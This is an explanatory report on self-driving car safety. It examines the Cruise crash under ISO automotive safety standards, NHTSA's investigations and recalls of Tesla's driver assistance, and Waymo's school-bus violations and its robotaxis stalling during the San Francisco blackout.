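A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to correct a malfunction, so many of its hazards would get a high rating under ISO 26262. The maker would have to work hard to prevent faults in the sensors, computers and brakes. But none of these had a relevant fault in the Cruise crash. The standard assumes that a function is safe if it works as intended, and Cruise intended its cars to pull over after a side impact.

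One could call the wrong side-impact result a systematic fault in the software. ISO acknowledges this reading in ISO 21448, but treats such weaknesses separately because they need different measures. The mislabelled map comes closest to an ordinary fault, but correcting it would have left the software unable to tell where the car had hit the pedestrian, and the next car to make this mistake might have been in an inner lane.

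### ISO 21448 and systems that work as built

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits on performance. An insufficiency does harm only when a triggering condition activates it. In the Cruise crash, the insufficiency was that the software could not reliably locate an impact with a person low on the ground. The triggering condition was a pedestrian lying in front of the car, mostly hidden from its lidars. Together they led the car to drive on, which was the hazardous behaviour.

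The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the maker knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses on a clear day and the car gives way | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera, and the maker knows it |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unusual vehicle that nobody tested for, but that the car handles well | Area 3: a situation nobody thought of, in which the car does something dangerous |

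The maker tries to shrink areas 2 and 3. It tests the known scenarios and changes the system, or restricts where it can operate, until the remaining risk is acceptable. It also searches for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long test drives and simulation. When it finds one, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and the maker can start to fix it.

The first part of the crash probably belonged in area 3. Koopman reports that Cruise's staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as an "insane hypothetical". The dragging is harder to excuse as unforeseeable, because any collision with a pedestrian can leave someone under the car. Engineers could have asked what the car would do next without imagining how the person got there. ISO 21448 also suggests reducing risk by restricting functions and handing over authority, which Cruise could have done, for example,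 by making the car wait for a remote operator.

Exponent did not review Cruise's safety processes, so its findings do not show whether the company followed ISO 21448. The standard would have required the right kind of analysis, but that analysis would have succeeded only if someone had raised the right scenario.

An earlier crash was a simpler failure. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Uber's specification had left out pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, so the software did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. In ISO's terms this is an insufficiency of specification. Better sensors would not have solved the problem, and tests based only on the specification would have missed it. But people cross outside crosswalks every day, so a basic check of the specification against ordinary street life should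 have found the omission. ISO published the first version of the SOTIF standard in 2019.

### Acceptance criteria and duties after release

A maker following ISO 21448 has to decide how much risk is acceptable. This acceptance criterion is based on traffic statistics and might be no more than one accident per so many kilometres. The maker also has to set a validation target for showing that it has met the criterion, such as a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. One criterion may need several targets, for instance one for city streets at night and one for motorways.

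The 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase, which requires the maker to watch for safety problems in use and have a process for evaluating and resolving them. Cruise did this kind of work after the San Francisco crash, when it spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to find out when the same thing could happen again. But Cruise did not pause its driverless fleet until 26 October, and Koopman argues that it should have done so straight after the crash. The same circumstances were unlikely to recur within three weeks, but Cruise could not be sure of this until it had finished the review.

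### Why mileage is not enough

The law firm that investigated Cruise's response repeated the company's statement that this was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. By the rule of three, five million miles without a pedestrian injury put the upper limit on the injury rate at 0.6 per million miles, with 95% confidence. One injury over that distance raises the limit to about 0.95.

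These limits also depend on how a company counts. NHTSA's closing document lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injury. The agency may have counted over a longer period or included cars with safety drivers, so the two figures may not conflict. But with three injuries in five million miles, the limit would be about 1.6 per million.

Mileage is even weaker evidence that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare. A scenario that occurs once in 10 million miles, on average, has a 61% chance of not occurring at all in five million. Suppose there are 100 such scenarios, all different, and the maker fixes each one perfectly the first time a car meets it. If each occurs at random with rate λ per mile, then after m miles the expected number that no car has met is

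100 × e^(−λm).

| Miles driven | Scenarios not yet met | Hazardous encounters still to expect per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 million | 61 | 6.1 |
| 10 million | 37 | 3.7 |
| 30 million | 5 | 0.5 |

After five million miles, the maker would have fixed 39 dangerous scenarios, but its cars would still run into an unfamiliar one about every 164,000 miles. Many of these encounters would end harmlessly, so the injury record could look good.

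The test distances also become impractical for rare and serious harm. To show that an event happens less than once per 100 million kilometres, a hundred cars averaging 30 km/h day and night would have to drive for more than 11 years without one, and the software would change many times in that time.

Makers therefore need tests that don't depend on situations arising by chance. ISO 21448 includes simulation, track tests and the deliberate introduction of possible triggering conditions. A track test with a dummy lying in front of a moving car takes an afternoon, and might well have revealed that Cruise's software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. Makers still need to test on real roads to find scenarios that nobody thinks to test.

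### ISO/PAS 8800 and the AI component

ISO 21448 mainly covers the vehicle and its functions. In December 2024, more than a year after the Cruise crash, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which extends both earlier standards to AI components such as a model that detects pedestrians. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

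The document gives makers a way to trace an unsafe output to its root cause, such as a gap in the training data. It treats a data set much like a safety-relevant part, with its own requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. The maker then combines its evidence in an assurance argument, a structured case that the AI component is safe enough for its particular use.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), written for the British standards body BSI, Richard Hawkins of the University of York works through the example of a stop sign detector. The maker first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles of driving would be acceptable. It then uses that figure, the car's stopping distance and how often the camera captures an image to set requirements for the model. For example, the model must detect a stop sign in 95% of the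 frames taken within 80 metres of it and locate the sign to within 1.2 metres.

A car gets many frames of each sign. If a model failed on 5% of frames and its errors were independent, the chance of it missing a sign in five frames in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about three in 10 million. But the errors usually aren't independent, because snow on a sign affects every frame. A model could therefore meet the 95% requirement overall and still miss nearly every snow-covered sign. The maker would need to make sure its data contain enough of these signs and check the results for them separately.

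A similar analysis at Cruise would have included checking whether the training data had examples of people who were falling, lying down or mostly hidden. The software's trouble with a tumbling pedestrian suggests such examples may have been scarce, but Exponent's redacted report does not describe the data. Better data might have helped the software keep track of her, but it would not have changed the decision to pull over without checking for a person under the car, which an analysis of the AI component alone could easily have missed.

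### The four failures in the standards

The two newer standards cover the four failures to different degrees. Neither is organised around these failures, so matching their clauses to the failures is approximate.

| Failure | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Triggering conditions (7.3); topics to observe in operation (13.3) | Definition of the expected inputs (9.5.3); data set maintenance (11.4.9); field data (14.7) |
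| Spurious correlation | Functional insufficiencies (7.3); verification of sensing (10.3) | Root causes (6.7.2); data set safety analysis (11.4.3) |
| Silent update | Resolving issues in operation (13.4) | Retraining, re-validation and re-approval (14.8.3) |
| Emergent behaviour | Unknown scenarios (11) | Safety validation (12.5.7); field risk evaluation (14.8.1) |

The ISO standards cover distribution shift better than other machine learning failures. They require a maker to define the conditions its system can handle, test it in those conditions, and watch for changes once it is in use. These requirements go further than the European Union's medical device law, which addresses the subject only in general terms.

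Spurious correlations are harder to catch. A stop-sign detector might learn to recognise the kind of junction where such signs usually stand and still do well in ordinary tests. A good data set analysis would include junctions without signs and signs in unusual places, but as with the chest X-ray models, someone has to suspect the shortcut first.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires the maker to approve a modified AI system again before releasing it. This would prevent careless releases, but a maker can approve its own update without telling a regulator or the public. The maker also has to notice changes that do not involve retraining. A new map can change what a car does even if every model stays the same, which is why ISO 21448 includes maps in its analysis.

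ISO 21448 covers emergent behaviour through its search for unknown scenarios. It also covers interactions between functions in one vehicle, such as the parking brake engaging during automated driving. Interactions between vehicles, such as two driverless cars blocking each other at a junction, would be harder to find.

### Whether the standards are complete enough for machine learning

Engineers can overlook an AI component because of its rating under ISO 26262. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that many engineers wrongly take a quality management (QM) rating to mean that a component cannot cause a safety hazard.

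One example is a car that offers hands-off driving only on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car then leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. Severity, exposure and controllability are each rated 2, which adds up to 6, so the component is QM. The reasoning is that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is allowed. But a driver may not know exactly where that is, and may trust the car's offer.

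Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needs further assessment, however rare the situation, because its severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore want a SOTIF analysis of every AI perception component, followed by the ISO/PAS 8800 process if that analysis reveals a hazard.

They also propose limits for the component, such as no more than one wrong classification of the road in ten hours. At 100 km/h, that is one error per 1,000 kilometres. Their example of an overall safety target is one undesired event per million kilometres. To meet that target, at most one in 1,000 of these errors could lead to an event. Whether that is realistic depends on how often drivers notice the mistake, and the QM rating was already based on an assumption about this.

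The example is hypothetical, so it does not show how often QM components cause crashes. It is also partly a criticism of how engineers use the standards, since ISO 21448 already covers the hazard. But ISO/PAS 8800 is for AI in safety-related functions, so a maker that wrongly classes a component as irrelevant to safety may never apply it.

ISO acknowledges some gaps in how its standards cover machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex on where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) notes that ISO 21448 has an annex called "Implications for Machine Learning". That annex is only informative, so a manufacturer can conform to the standard without following its advice.

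The best defence of the standards is in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, where ISO explains that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and is changing too fast, for one document to set detailed requirements. ISO instead offers principles for building an argument for each project. This is reasonable, because a detection rate that is adequate for stop signs could be far too low for pedestrians. Hawkins's example also shows that engineers can turn the principles into testable requirements.

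This approach is weak because the maker chooses the requirements and judges its own argument. A company that never considered a person under the car could still produce a long and well-organised case for its software. An independent assessor with the power to reject the case would be a much better safeguard.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a regulation or contract requires them. A carmaker can require its suppliers to follow them, and some approval rules outside the United States require a safety case for automated driving. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule required Cruise to show anyone that it had looked for unknown hazardous scenarios before putting its cars on the road.

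## Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility and its over-the-air updates

Tesla sells its cars to the public and sends them new driving software over the internet, whereas Cruise owned its robotaxis and could update or park the whole fleet at will. Tesla's two driver assistance systems are Autopilot, which combines cruise control with automatic steering, and Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles city streets, traffic lights and turns. Despite FSD's name, both are "Level 2" systems on the industry's scale of automation, which means a driver must watch the road and take over when necessary.

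No federal standard sets how well a driver-assistance system must drive, and Tesla can release a new version without approval. According to *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026), Tesla began sending out FSD version 15, which upgrades every part of the driving network, on 21 November 2026. It went first to customers with newer Model Y cars in the United States and Canada (Schock, 2026, *Tesla FSD v15 startet*), and Tesla planned a wider release for December. In Europe, an authority must approve the system first, and UN Regulation 156 governs later updates.

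If a new version is dangerous, NHTSA has to establish that after its release. The agency starts with a preliminary evaluation, which it must upgrade to an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to Just Auto. If the maker refuses the recall, NHTSA may have to prove the defect in court.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD, covering about 2.4 million cars, after four reports of crashes in poor visibility. The agency upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars. By then NHTSA had found nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, and was looking into six more.

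Tesla's cars combined cameras with radar until mid-2021, when the company began to rely on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) alleges that this software fails in common conditions such as glare. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In several, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

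Such a late warning is almost useless. A car at 65 mph covers about 95 feet per second, so a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond will travel nearly 240 feet before braking.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA, which was investigating the safety feature, still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

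On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The maximum fine for not answering is about $139 million. The investigation seems to have still been open on 5 December, when the Chinese car column 试驾备忘录 (2026) described it in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* without mentioning a recall.

Tesla defends its reliance on cameras. According to 试驾备忘录, its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that using several kinds of sensor is riskier than using one, because conflicting data confuse the system. Tesla tried its own high-resolution radar in some cars, then dropped it. In April 2025, Tesla also said that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked for the tests used to support that statement.

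### Too little training data, or too little in the image

Fog and glare are a distribution shift if the model learned mostly from clear images. In that case, Tesla could fix much of the problem by training on more images of fog and glare. But glare can also remove the vehicle ahead from the image, and training cannot recover information that the camera did not capture. The car would then need another sensor, or would have to slow down and hand control to the driver in good time. This second problem is closer to what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency.

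NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust it used to train and test the models that detect poor visibility, and how often those models were right and wrong. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The FDA's draft guidance recommends that device makers describe their training and test data before sale, whereas NHTSA was asking for comparable information five years after Tesla began to drop radar.

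Because poor visibility is rare, even a good detector of it would give mostly false alarms. If the cameras cannot see properly in one minute of driving out of 1,000, a detector that catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the others would give more than ten false alarms for every true one. Drivers would get annoyed, and the maker would be tempted to raise the alarm's threshold or make it less intrusive. Either change would make the true alarms less useful.

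In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why it made these changes and whether its efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real hazards. Tesla had a reason to reduce false braking, since the agency had been investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla cars since 2022. The agency closed that investigation in July 2026 because it had found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

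### What carmakers have to report

NHTSA learned of most of the visibility crashes through its Standing General Order, issued in June 2021. Under the order, carmakers must report certain crashes if a driver assistance or automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact. For driver assistance, the original order covered crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a car needed towing, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Carmakers had to report these within a day of learning about them.

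In June 2025 NHTSA amended the order. Makers now have five days to report a crash instead of one, and they no longer have to report a driver assistance crash just because a car needed towing. The change reduces their paperwork on minor crashes, and the longer deadline hardly matters in an investigation that lasts years. Dropping the crashes that only involved towing could matter more. Seven of the nine visibility crashes have report numbers under the order, and at least four of those seven caused no reported injury. Under the amended order, Tesla would have to report such crashes only if an airbag deployed or the car hit a vulnerable road user. NHTSA started its investigation based on four reports, so losing one or two could delay the next investigation of this kind.

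The order also leaves out near misses and miles driven. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage, so NHTSA separately asked Tesla for the monthly miles driven with each system on.

A maker can report only the crashes it knows about. This can be unfair to Tesla, because its cars send back a lot of data, while a maker with less connected cars may never hear of similar crashes. But Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA has opened a separate inquiry into Tesla's crash reporting.

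The public sees less than the agency does because makers can ask the agency to keep parts of their reports confidential. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, for reasons Tesla redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also encountered redacted records.

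A report that a driver-assistance system was on during a crash does not show that the system caused it. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

### A faulty release in October 2021

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new software version to about 11,700 cars whose owners were testing FSD. A communication error in the cars made them detect other vehicles inconsistently, so the software could calculate a negative speed for those vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, this could set off false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking.

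Drivers noticed the problem by the next morning. Tesla switched off the two features in affected cars, tested a corrected version overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. On Tuesday it decided to file a recall, according to a timeline in Electrek (2021). This took about three days, and no owner had to visit a workshop.

This was an ordinary software fault that affected a neural network's output. It was easy to find because it happened often and drivers could feel it, and Tesla's engineers could check whether the new version still produced it. Tesla had also limited the release to a small group of testers.

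According to NHTSA, as quoted by InsideEVs, a maker must file a recall notice for any over-the-air update that mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk. Tesla has objected to calling a software fix a "recall". The filing requires the maker to describe the defect and the remedy to NHTSA and notify owners, and it lets the agency later check whether the remedy worked.

It is hard to decide whether an update requires a recall, because a maker can present almost any improvement as routine. In the visibility investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla whether it intended to file a recall for each relevant update and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons. Until the agency and the company settle that question, Tesla can keep changing the software without a recall.

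### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

Tesla's largest driver assistance recall concerned how drivers used Autopilot. The company filed it on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. The recall covered every car with any version of the system, about two million in the United States. Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although it disagreed with NHTSA's conclusions about the crashes. The remedy was an update that added warnings and checks on the driver.

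In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy works. The agency had three main reasons:

- At least 20 cars with the update had crashed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).
- When NHTSA tested cars with the camera obscured, it could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.
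- Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, as Electrek (2024) reports.

The 20 crashes are the weakest of these reasons. If the old software would have led to 25 crashes over the same period, with a standard deviation of 5, then 20 crashes could reflect a modest improvement or only chance. Tesla also released other safety updates after the recall, so it would be hard to tell from later crash data which change had helped.

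The opt-in is much stronger evidence, because the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are probably the least likely to turn on a feature that restrains them. One such feature slowed the car more noticeably when Autopilot switched off, so that the driver would realise they had to take over. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2024) that he doubted much analysis had shown the changes would improve safety.

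A traditional recall often fails because owners do not bring their cars in. An over-the-air recall can reach nearly every car and still fail if the new software does not solve the problem, so a high completion rate is poor evidence that the recall has worked.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million cars with FSD over traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. Most often, cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Some cars stopped at the red light, then set off while it was still red.

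Drivers' complaints were the source for 44 of the 58 incidents, but for none of the nine crashes in the visibility investigation. A driver can easily tell that the car has run a red light, but cannot know that it has stopped detecting the road properly until something goes wrong. The American system relies on people noticing problems, so it is much better at catching failures like running a red light.

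Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has taken action there. NHTSA has not said what caused them. If the cause was a map error, Tesla's action may be enough. But the software may have learned a spurious correlation, such as starting to move when cars in the next lane do. In that case, fixing one junction would leave the fault in place at others with a similar layout.

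By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the Standing General Order and four media reports (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). The agency asked Tesla for detailed records of each incident, including whether an attentive driver could have prevented it. Tesla asked for more time because it was answering three large requests at once and had 8,313 records left to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026). The agency moved the deadline for some answers to 23 February 2026. The investigation has not so far led to a recall.

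### Fast repair and fast spread

Updating cars remotely is a safety benefit because the repair does not depend on owners visiting a workshop. Requiring approval for every update would delay fixes, and a fault that makes a car brake for no reason on a motorway should not go unrepaired for months.

But over-the-air updates can spread a fault to millions of cars within days. Makers limit this risk by releasing a version to a small group first, as Tesla did in 2021 and again with version 15. This works better for common faults than for rare ones. If cars with a new version drive 100,000 miles a day during a trial and 10 million miles a day after full release, a fault that occurs at the same rate per mile will appear about 100 times as often after release.

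| Fault | During the trial | After full release |
|---|---|---|
| False braking, once per 1,000 miles | 100 a day | 10,000 a day |
| Crash in glare, once per 5 million miles | One every 50 days | 2 a day |

The trial would reveal the false braking within hours. But over two weeks, it would have only about a 25% chance of producing at least one crash in glare, and a single crash might look like bad luck. In the first two weeks after full release, there would be about 28 such crashes.

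A fast repair also helps only after someone has recognised the fault. Tesla fixed the 2021 release in less than two days, but three years after the fatal crash in poor visibility, NHTSA had not determined whether there was a defect.

Tesla may have replaced the software by the time the agency finishes investigating it. The company could reasonably argue that crashes from 2023 are weak evidence about version 15, because it has a new vision model. For the same reason, the miles that earlier versions drove safely are also weaker evidence about the new one. Tesla claims that version 15 cuts the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25, but according to Faisal it has not published the rate itself or the data behind it.

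A lighter rule than approval would require carmakers to notify NHTSA when they release significant updates, and to include the test results and a list of the cars affected. The agency already asks for some of this information during investigations, including changes planned for the next 120 days. Requiring it for every significant update would not delay repairs, and Tesla would have had to tell NHTSA when it released the new visibility software and which cars received it.

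### What difference the driver makes

The driver is legally responsible for a car with Level 2 assistance at all times, including for obeying traffic signals, but the maker still has its own duties. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it found that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision (NHTSA, 2024). In its investigation into traffic violations, the agency is examining whether FSD acts too unexpectedly for the driver to have a real chance to intervene.

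Courts can also hold the maker liable. Accardi's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* mentions a $329 million jury verdict against Tesla. The jury put most of the blame for that crash on the driver, so Tesla was liable for only part of that amount.

Drivers prevent some crashes. Of the 58 incidents in the traffic investigation, 44 did not end in a crash, and at least some of those drivers probably braked or steered in time. But people are bad at monitoring a system when they rarely have to intervene. Electrek estimates that version 15 would go about 50,000 miles between critical interventions if Tesla's claim is right, which implies about 2,000 miles for the previous version. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to intervene about every two months with the previous version and about every four years with version 15.

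Suppose drivers who have to step in every two months fail to do so 1% of the time, and drivers who have to step in every four years fail 10% of the time. The old version would then crash once per 200,000 miles and the new one once per 500,000, so software that is 25 times better would make the car only 2.5 times safer. These failure rates are invented, but they show why a maker cannot assume that the driver will catch what the software misses.

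NHTSA has also asked Tesla to explain 15 public statements, including Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and a video of a driver making espresso on the road. Tesla's website states that the driver must supervise the car, but drivers who believe the posts will pay less attention in fog, when they are most likely to have to take over.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla also began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a driverless car that has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla itself had certified that the car met all applicable federal standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit of that certification the day service began, and will examine how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some of the standards did not apply.

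## Waymo's school-bus recall and the San Francisco blackout

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Its cars share the same software, so if one car makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. In December, many of them stopped at dark traffic lights in San Francisco and held up traffic. Meanwhile, Waymo's published crash rates were far lower than those of human drivers.

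### How the violations came to light

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off, and down the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists a media report as its only source. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

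Most of the evidence came from a school district in Austin, Texas. In 2024 the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass them (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By October 2025 the cameras had recorded 12 passes by Waymo cars (NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*). The count reached 19 by 20 November and 24 by mid-January. By March the district had issued 25 tickets (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

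Waymo noticed the problem at about the same time. Its monitoring detected a first case on 22 September, and its engineers looked for the cause in October because such events had become more frequent (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). But NHTSA's standing order on crash reports did not cover these incidents because there had been no crash. When a Waymo car struck a child near a California school in January 2026, a report under that order prompted the investigation (NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026)).

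Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 passes a year, or about 190 a week if the school year has 36 weeks. The district counted about 1.5 a week by Waymo cars, or 0.8% of the total. Waymo had about 3,000 cars nationwide, spread over six metropolitan areas, so its share of Austin's traffic was probably well below 0.8%. If so, its cars were worse than the average driver at stopping for school buses. A proper comparison needs the number of stopped buses that Waymo cars encountered, which NHTSA requested in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

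Tickets also affect a fleet differently from human drivers. The district's annual ticket count used to be 10,000 to 12,000, and its transport director credits the drop to fewer repeat offenders. Waymo paid $7,500 for 25 tickets at $300 each, but its cars kept passing buses until engineers changed the software. However, one good update can correct every car in the fleet at once, which is not possible with 3,000 human drivers who have to be ticketed individually.

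### A new release and an old feature

Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which it deployed widely in mid-September. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and moved the car on.

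This was a regression, meaning an update broke something that had worked before. It also resembles emergent behaviour inside a single car, because the feature and the new predictions each had a sensible purpose and the fault appeared only when Waymo combined them. According to the recall report, all 3,067 recalled systems had the defect.

A stopped school bus is a known scenario, so a developer could check for such a regression by running the new software on recorded encounters. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 1,500 encounters to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears in one in 500.

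Waymo has since recalled its software for other faults. In May 2026 it reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). In July it reported that they might drive at speed into motorway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). The second reason resembles the school bus fault, in which the software also put one sensible goal ahead of a more important one, a problem that testing each goal separately would not reveal.

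### Violations after the fix

Waymo installed a correction across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the district's lawyers complained of five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had assured them by letter that updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

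Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet. But Waymo refused to pause, and the violations continued after the rollout was complete. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked whether Waymo had a fix and planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later, and Waymo filed it on 10 December. By then, every car had the remedy. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, and the district's transport director counted two or three more violations after that.

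At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

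The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Audacy. The NTSB cannot order a recall. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified, the total number of which is confidential, came after the fix (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). This may be less serious than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the agency could have collected later incidents over a much longer period.

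Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Schools were closed for part of that time. But at the old rate, Austin's cameras would have caught about 18 violations in the first 12 weeks of the autumn term, so zero in that period would be a real improvement.

The documents therefore support both explanations, a regression and a wider weakness around school buses. Waymo's report establishes the regression but links it to only 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. At least seven of the district's first 19 violations are not among those 12, though some may not have led to a citation by then. The January case shows that a car could pass a bus without the regression. Nobody has published the causes of the other later cases, so it is unclear how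 many were due to remote workers and how many to the software.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's remote checks had caused a different problem three weeks before the remote worker's mistake in Austin. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, some with queues behind them. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

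Waymo published an explanation on its blog three days later. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the software sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage produced so many requests at once that responses were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was much smaller.

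A single car that waits a minute for an answer does little harm. But suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 cars share 20 remote workers, who each take a minute to answer a request. The workers can answer 20 requests a minute, so delays grow when the cars send more than that. Waymo described the same mechanism.

| | Ordinary evening | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between a car's requests | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
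| Typical wait for an answer | About 1 minute | About 20 minutes |
| Cars standing still at any time | About 13 | About 400 |

Once the workers are fully occupied, the number of cars standing still is

N − c × d,

where N is the number of cars, c is the number of answers per minute and d is the driving time between requests. During the power cut this is 800 − 20 × 20 = 400. If the cars needed an answer every 40 minutes, the workers would just about keep up. So a threefold rise in requests leaves about 30 times as many cars standing in the road.

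Other drivers can usually get around one stopped car, or someone can move it. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin, and a police officer drove the car away within two minutes. The police could not do that for hundreds of cars during a blackout, when they also have to direct traffic at junctions.

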